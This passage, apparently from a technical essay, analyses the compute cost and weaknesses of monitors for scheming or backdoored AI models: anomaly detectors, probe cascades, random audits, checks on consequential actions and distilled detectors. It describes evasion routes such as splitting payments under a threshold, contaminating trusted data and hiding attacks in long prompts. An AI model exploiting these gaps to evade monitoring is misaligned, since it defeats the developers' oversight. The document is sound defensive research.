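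| Detector | Extra forward passes per input | Source of the figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Diagonal distance, all layers | Under 0.001 | Measured throughput |
| Full Mahalanobis distance, 32 layers | 0.08 | Arithmetic |
| Activation-matched reference model | 1 | Arithmetic |
| Attribution patching | 2 | Arithmetic |
| Functional attribution, 250 steps | 250 | Number of steps |
| Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Number of steps |

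### What can pass unnoticed

These detectors have no explanation to check against, so they can't give the guarantee that ARC wants. They can miss an anomaly that leaves the chosen statistic unchanged.

The Mahalanobis distance would miss the anomaly in the earlier example of three activations whose product is normally +1. Since the covariances between the activations are zero, every combination of +1 and −1 is √3 from the average. The anomalous combination (−1, −1, −1) therefore gets the same score as the normal ones, however much trusted data the developer collects.

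Functional attribution could miss an anomaly that uses the same parameters as good behaviour. A financial assistant might use the same knowledge of companies, banks and tax law to invest money and to launder it. Changing the weights that store this knowledge would affect its confidence in both plans, so the model's losses on the two plans could rise and fall together. The argument about flat directions is more convincing for a backdoor added to a finished model than for a scheming model, which might use its ordinary planning ability to decide when to defect.

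Both kinds of detector also depend on a trusted set, and the developer has to trust the mechanisms behind the model's outputs on that set as well as the outputs themselves. In a test by Keenan and colleagues, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the reference images contained the backdoor's trigger. For a version that compares inputs class by class, it fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A scheming model that had behaved well throughout training might contaminate the whole set, because its good behaviour on every trusted sample would come from the plan the developer wanted to detect.

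The opposite error is to flag harmless outputs because the input is unfamiliar. Keenan and colleagues consider it a strength that their method also detects pictures unlike the training data, but in MAD an unfamiliar picture alone doesn't justify an alarm.

The researchers who built these detectors mostly present them as additions to other safeguards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they help in this role. The researchers trained guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe, and tested them on seven types of misbehaviour missing from the training data, such as lying about a failed tool call. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how surprising the text was raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a larger improvement than using a guard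 model with 20 times as many parameters. The combination still missed more than half of the failures, but it requires little extra compute for a developer who already runs a guard model.

Keenan and colleagues similarly suggest using functional attribution to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute. They accept that it takes too much compute to replace activation monitors. Because it doesn't use activations, they expect it to make different mistakes, so an attacker would have to fool two unrelated tests. They haven't yet measured how often the two kinds of detector miss the same anomalies.

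## Ways to lower the cost per input and what each does to the guarantee

If a detector is too slow to run on every output, a developer could run it only on the outputs that a faster one flags, as Keenan and colleagues suggest. There are at least four other ways to reduce the per-input cost, c. The developer could shorten the explanation, check inputs at random, check only the actions that could do serious harm, or train a fast network to imitate the slow detector. All five methods give up part of the guarantee that ARC wants, and which part depends on the method.

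Google DeepMind and Anthropic have measured how much compute screening takes for their own models. The figures below for random checks, selective checks and imitation are calculated by assuming that the slow check takes 65,536 passes, as estimated earlier, and that a developer would add at most 10% more compute.

### Shortening the explanation

Suppose an estimator uses each of an explanation's m terms once per input, with one multiplication per term. If a forward pass takes P multiplications, c is about m/P. For the seven-billion-multiplication model used earlier, keeping c at 1% allows 70 million terms. Using fewer terms lowers c, but a shorter explanation usually supports a weaker conclusion.

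Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured this trade-off on a very small problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that put a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and compared how much computation each proof took with how high a bound it could establish.

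The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. The model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies the number with the most attention. A "cubic" proof uses part of this knowledge and needs to examine only inputs with at most three different numbers. "Sub-cubic" proofs use more of it and consider only two numbers at a time, assuming the worst case for the third.

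| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Failures it can't rule out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

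The averaging trick in the last two rows doubles the proven accuracy with about the same compute, so a better explanation can help as much as a longer one. For example, suppose a model is right whenever the sum of two scores is positive. Depending on a hidden setting, either the first score is 10 and the second is within 1 of 0, or the first is 0 and the second is within 1 of 10. The sum is always at least 9, but taking the lowest value of each score separately gives 0 and −1, which doesn't show that the sum is positive. If the predictable part of the second score is first moved into the first, the first is always 10 and the second is never below −1, which proves that the sum is at least 9.

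These proofs concern accuracy over all inputs, so a developer would produce them once, as part of A. But the reason they weaken would also apply to a check run on every input. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything its explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting proof established almost nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

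Heuristic arguments avoid this problem by estimating the errors instead of bounding them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a heuristic explanation of the same small model, which roughly follows the cubic proof. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven figures are, but the developer loses certainty, because a heuristic estimate can be too high as well as too low.

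### How much of an explanation can a developer cut?

ARC scores explanations with a method called surprise accounting, which adds two amounts measured in bits. A good explanation has a low total. The first amount is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many free choices it contains. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes eight input bits and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. The last column of the table gives each explanation's estimate of how often the circuit outputs FALSE.

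| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total | Estimated chance of FALSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 25% |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 22% |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0% |

The complete explanation is that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Most of the benefit comes from the last seven bits. If FALSE were a catastrophe and the developer could use only 16 bits, the estimator would report a 22% risk when the real risk is zero. So shortening an explanation doesn't always reduce accuracy gradually, and one that is only slightly too short can lose nearly all of the benefit.

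Surprise accounting is also only weakly related to c, because it counts bits, not running time. "The output is the trillionth binary digit of π" is a short explanation that takes a lot of computation to use. The explanation with the lowest total surprise might therefore be too slow to check on every input.

Shortening the explanation affects the guarantee differently in each method. In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), it should mainly cause false alarms, because the estimator has fewer reasons to expect a low loss. In low probability estimation (LPE), it can make the estimator miss a danger, for example by treating conditions that always occur together as independent.

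A shortened proof has neither problem, because its bound is still true. But a proof that at most 4.7% of outputs are catastrophic would be too weak to be useful.

### Screening with a cheaper test

In a two-stage system, a cheap test that costs c₁ runs on every input and passes on a fraction f to a slow check that costs c₂. As in the earlier formula for reviewing false alarms, the average cost per input is

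c = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use this formula for filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. They count only harmless inputs in f because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. The table applies the formula to much slower second stages and leaves out c₁.

| Fraction passed on, f | Slow check of 1,000 passes | Slow check of 65,536 passes |
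|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 6,554 |
| 1% | 10 | 655 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 in a million | 0.0015 | 0.1 |

To keep the overhead of a 65,536-pass check below 10%, the developer can send it at most about 1.5 of every million inputs, or about 1,500 of every billion.

The low-compute test in recent systems is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations the model already computes. Unlike the activation-distance detectors in the previous section, a probe is trained on labelled examples of the behaviour it should catch. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a three-billion-parameter model with the usual setup, which runs a separate guard model first. Even the slowest probe was more than twice as fast as the setup with the smallest guard model and used a gigabyte less memory.

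### What screening has cost in practice

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built to protect Claude Opus 4. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If one run of the second stage counts as 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 per input. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share the paper reports.

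The best way to save more compute was therefore to reduce the amount used by the first stage. Anthropic replaced that stage with a probe and combined another probe with the second-stage classifier, which reduced the system's compute by a further factor of eight. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the original version. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

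Google DeepMind found similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model prompted to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

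These systems can send 8% or 10% of their traffic to a second stage because that stage is a language model that uses at most about as much compute as the one it protects. A heuristic estimator that took 65,536 passes would need a first stage that flags far fewer inputs. Even if the first stage wrongly flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, as Kramár and colleagues' selected probe did, the estimator would add an average of about 460 passes per prompt.

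A stricter first stage misses more cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. The probes used about a millionth of the compute of the language models they were compared with. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes would work better as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where they catch many more cases. If the second stage takes 65,536 passes, those false alarms would add about 13,000 to 26,000 passes per input on average.

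If the developer instead allowed only 1.5 false alarms in a million, the probe would catch about 0.6% of the high-stakes cases. The whole system would then miss more than 99% of them, even if the slow estimator were perfect. Both figures assume, as in the previous section's estimates, that the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Nobody has tested a probe at such a low false-alarm rate.

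A high AUROC for the first stage doesn't rule this out. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested alarms for AI agents on four targets and found that a good AUROC did not determine whether a particular threshold would meet a developer's requirements.

### Which inputs can a screen safely clear?

With ordinary screening, the full guarantee applies only to inputs that reach the slow check. For the rest, the developer relies on how well the first stage performed on known examples. Cunningham and colleagues treat an input as harmless if their first stage doesn't pass it on. They note that this could help an attacker who finds the weaker first-stage model easier to fool, since the stronger model would never see the attack.

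Screening keeps the slow check's full guarantee if the first stage calculates an upper limit on the score that the slow check would return. Suppose the slow check flags scores above 5. If an input's limit is 3, the slow check would clear it, so the developer can skip the slow check. If the limit is 7, the score might be 2 or 6, so the developer has to run the slow check. The quick bound for the knapsack problem, described earlier, works this way.

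The saving depends on how tight the limits are. If they are loose, almost every input goes to the second stage and f is close to 1. The results for small transformers are discouraging, because the bounds that took little compute were loose even with one layer. Nobody has shown that a limit of this kind could clear all but 1.5 in a million inputs to a large language model.

### Random checks

A developer could also choose inputs at random and run the slow check on a fraction q of them. This costs an average of q × c₂ per input. If the model fails k times and the slow check recognises every failure it sees, the chance of catching at least one is

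1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The developer must select each output for checking independently, and the model must have no way to predict which ones the developer will check. The failures don't have to be independent of each other. The table assumes a slow check takes 65,536 passes.

| Share checked, q | Extra passes per input | Chance of catching 1 failure | At least one of 1,000 | At least one of a million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
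| 1.5 in a million | 0.1 | 0.00015% | 0.15% | 78% |
| 15 in a million | 1 | 0.0015% | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 655 | 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are useful against small harms that a model repeats very often. Suppose a customer-service model wrongly charges people a dollar each. At the lowest rate in the table, the developer would discover this after about 670,000 overcharges on average, and could then refund everyone. Like the spot checks discussed under safe distillation, random checks are nearly useless against a single irreversible act. Even if a check selected the harmful output, it would prevent the harm only if the developer held the output back until the check finished.

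Checking a random sample of outputs gives a statistical limit on how often the model fails. If 1,500 random checks out of a billion outputs find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of the outputs were failures, which still allows for about two million of them. The limit doesn't cover outputs the model produces later. The individual checks may be mechanistic in ARC's sense, but the conclusion about unchecked outputs comes from ordinary sampling.

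Random checks could improve a screening system by testing some of the inputs that the first stage clears. A thousand checks per billion inputs would add about 6.6% to the compute. They would probably reveal a first stage that misses a common type of failure, but not one that misses a single catastrophic plan.

### Checking only consequential actions

Most of what an AI agent does can't cause a catastrophe. An agent that manages a company's accounts might read files and draft emails all day and make only a few payments. If a fraction g of its actions are consequential, and deciding which ones costs c_d per action, the average cost is

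c = c_d + g × c₂

The arithmetic is the same as for screening, but the first stage selects actions by how much harm they could do rather than by whether they look suspicious. A payment of $10 million would get the full check even if it seemed entirely normal.

With a 10% overhead, the developer can check one action in 10,000 using a 1,000-pass check such as functional attribution, or one in about 655,000 using a 65,536-pass check. The second rate is probably too low for an agent that makes payments every day. If two in every 1,000 actions were payments, running the 65,536-pass check on all of them would add an average of 131 passes per action.

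Screening can catch more bad actions with the same number of slow checks if it is limited to consequential actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is consequential, and a probe passes 0.15% of those to the slow check. The developer still runs the slow check on 1.5 actions in a million, but the probe's false-alarm rate can be 1,000 times higher than if it screened every action. If it performed like the probe in the earlier example, it would catch about 21% of the bad consequential actions instead of 0.6%.

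The guarantee now depends on the rule that decides which actions are consequential. A fixed list, such as "all payments above $10,000", takes almost no compute to apply, and every action on it gets the full check. But an agent could move more than a million dollars in 102 payments of $9,900 without triggering the check. The accomplice in the earlier vault example poses a similar problem, since hiring somebody doesn't look dangerous unless the developer knows what that person will do.

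A classifier could use more context than a list, but it would also make mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues describe "high-stakes" as fuzzy and subjective. GPT-4o labelled their examples, so their probes may have learned only its interpretation of the term. One probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. These probes also classify conversations, whereas a developer would need to judge the effects of actions, which is close to what the catastrophe detector itself has to do.

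It may be safer to limit what unchecked actions can do. If an agent has read-only access to the accounts and must request permission for every payment, the developer doesn't need a classifier to pick out the payments. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible when there isn't enough evidence to support an alarm threshold. Restricting permissions works for payments but not for actions such as giving advice, where the harm comes from how somebody else uses the advice.

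### Training a fast network to imitate the estimator

The remaining option is to run the slow estimator on many inputs before deployment and train a small network to predict its results. In deployment, only the small network runs. If D is the number of training inputs and c_s is the cost of running the small network, then, ignoring the compute for training it,

A = D × c₂ and c = c_s

With a million training inputs and a 65,536-pass estimator, A is about 65.5 billion passes. That adds 65.5 passes per input when spread over a billion inputs, or 0.07 over a trillion. If the small network works like a probe, c could be well below 1% of a pass.

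*Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a break-even formula for a related case, a monitor that saves compute by stopping an agent's task early when it is likely to fail. The monitor breaks even after a number of uses equal to its one-off compute divided by its net saving per use. For imitation, the one-off compute is 65.5 billion passes and the saving is almost 65,536 passes per input, so the small network breaks even after about a million inputs, and compute is not the obstacle to using it.

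A small network trained to imitate the slow estimator is not mechanistic, so it loses the property that justified the estimator's run time. It learns only from the inputs it has seen. If the model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random training inputs will almost certainly all be labelled "safe", and a network that always answers "safe" will match every label. The developer could add artificial failures, but the network would then be learning to recognise failures that somebody had already thought of.

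No complete estimator exists to test this on, but production probes show how badly a learned detector can do outside its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe on short prompts. It missed 10% of short attacks, but 88% of attacks hidden in long prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simpler probe that averages scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. Averaging can hide a strong signal in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each scored 10 and the other 900,000 scored 0, the average would be only about 0.001.

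Training the first probe on long prompts reduced its misses to about 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Other designs, such as one that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3% to 5% of the long attacks after training on short prompts alone. Developers can therefore fix this kind of failure once they know to test for it, as they did with long prompts, but nobody knows what would trigger a scheming model.

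McKenzie and colleagues found that even 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it significantly. A developer could keep running the slow estimator on a few real inputs and retraining the small network on the results. This would help the network keep up with gradual changes in how people use the model, but not with the first appearance of a new kind of failure.

Part of the guarantee would survive if the small network had to output evidence that a fast program could check. For example, the earlier test deletes some of the actions in a plan to see whether two cameras then disagree. A small network could learn to pick the subset of actions whose deletion is most likely to expose tampering, and the developer would need only one prediction to test it. If the cameras disagreed, the developer would have the same evidence that the full search would have found, however the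 network was trained. But if they agreed, the network might have picked the wrong subset. The developer could therefore trust an alarm as much as one from the slow method, but should trust the absence of an alarm less.
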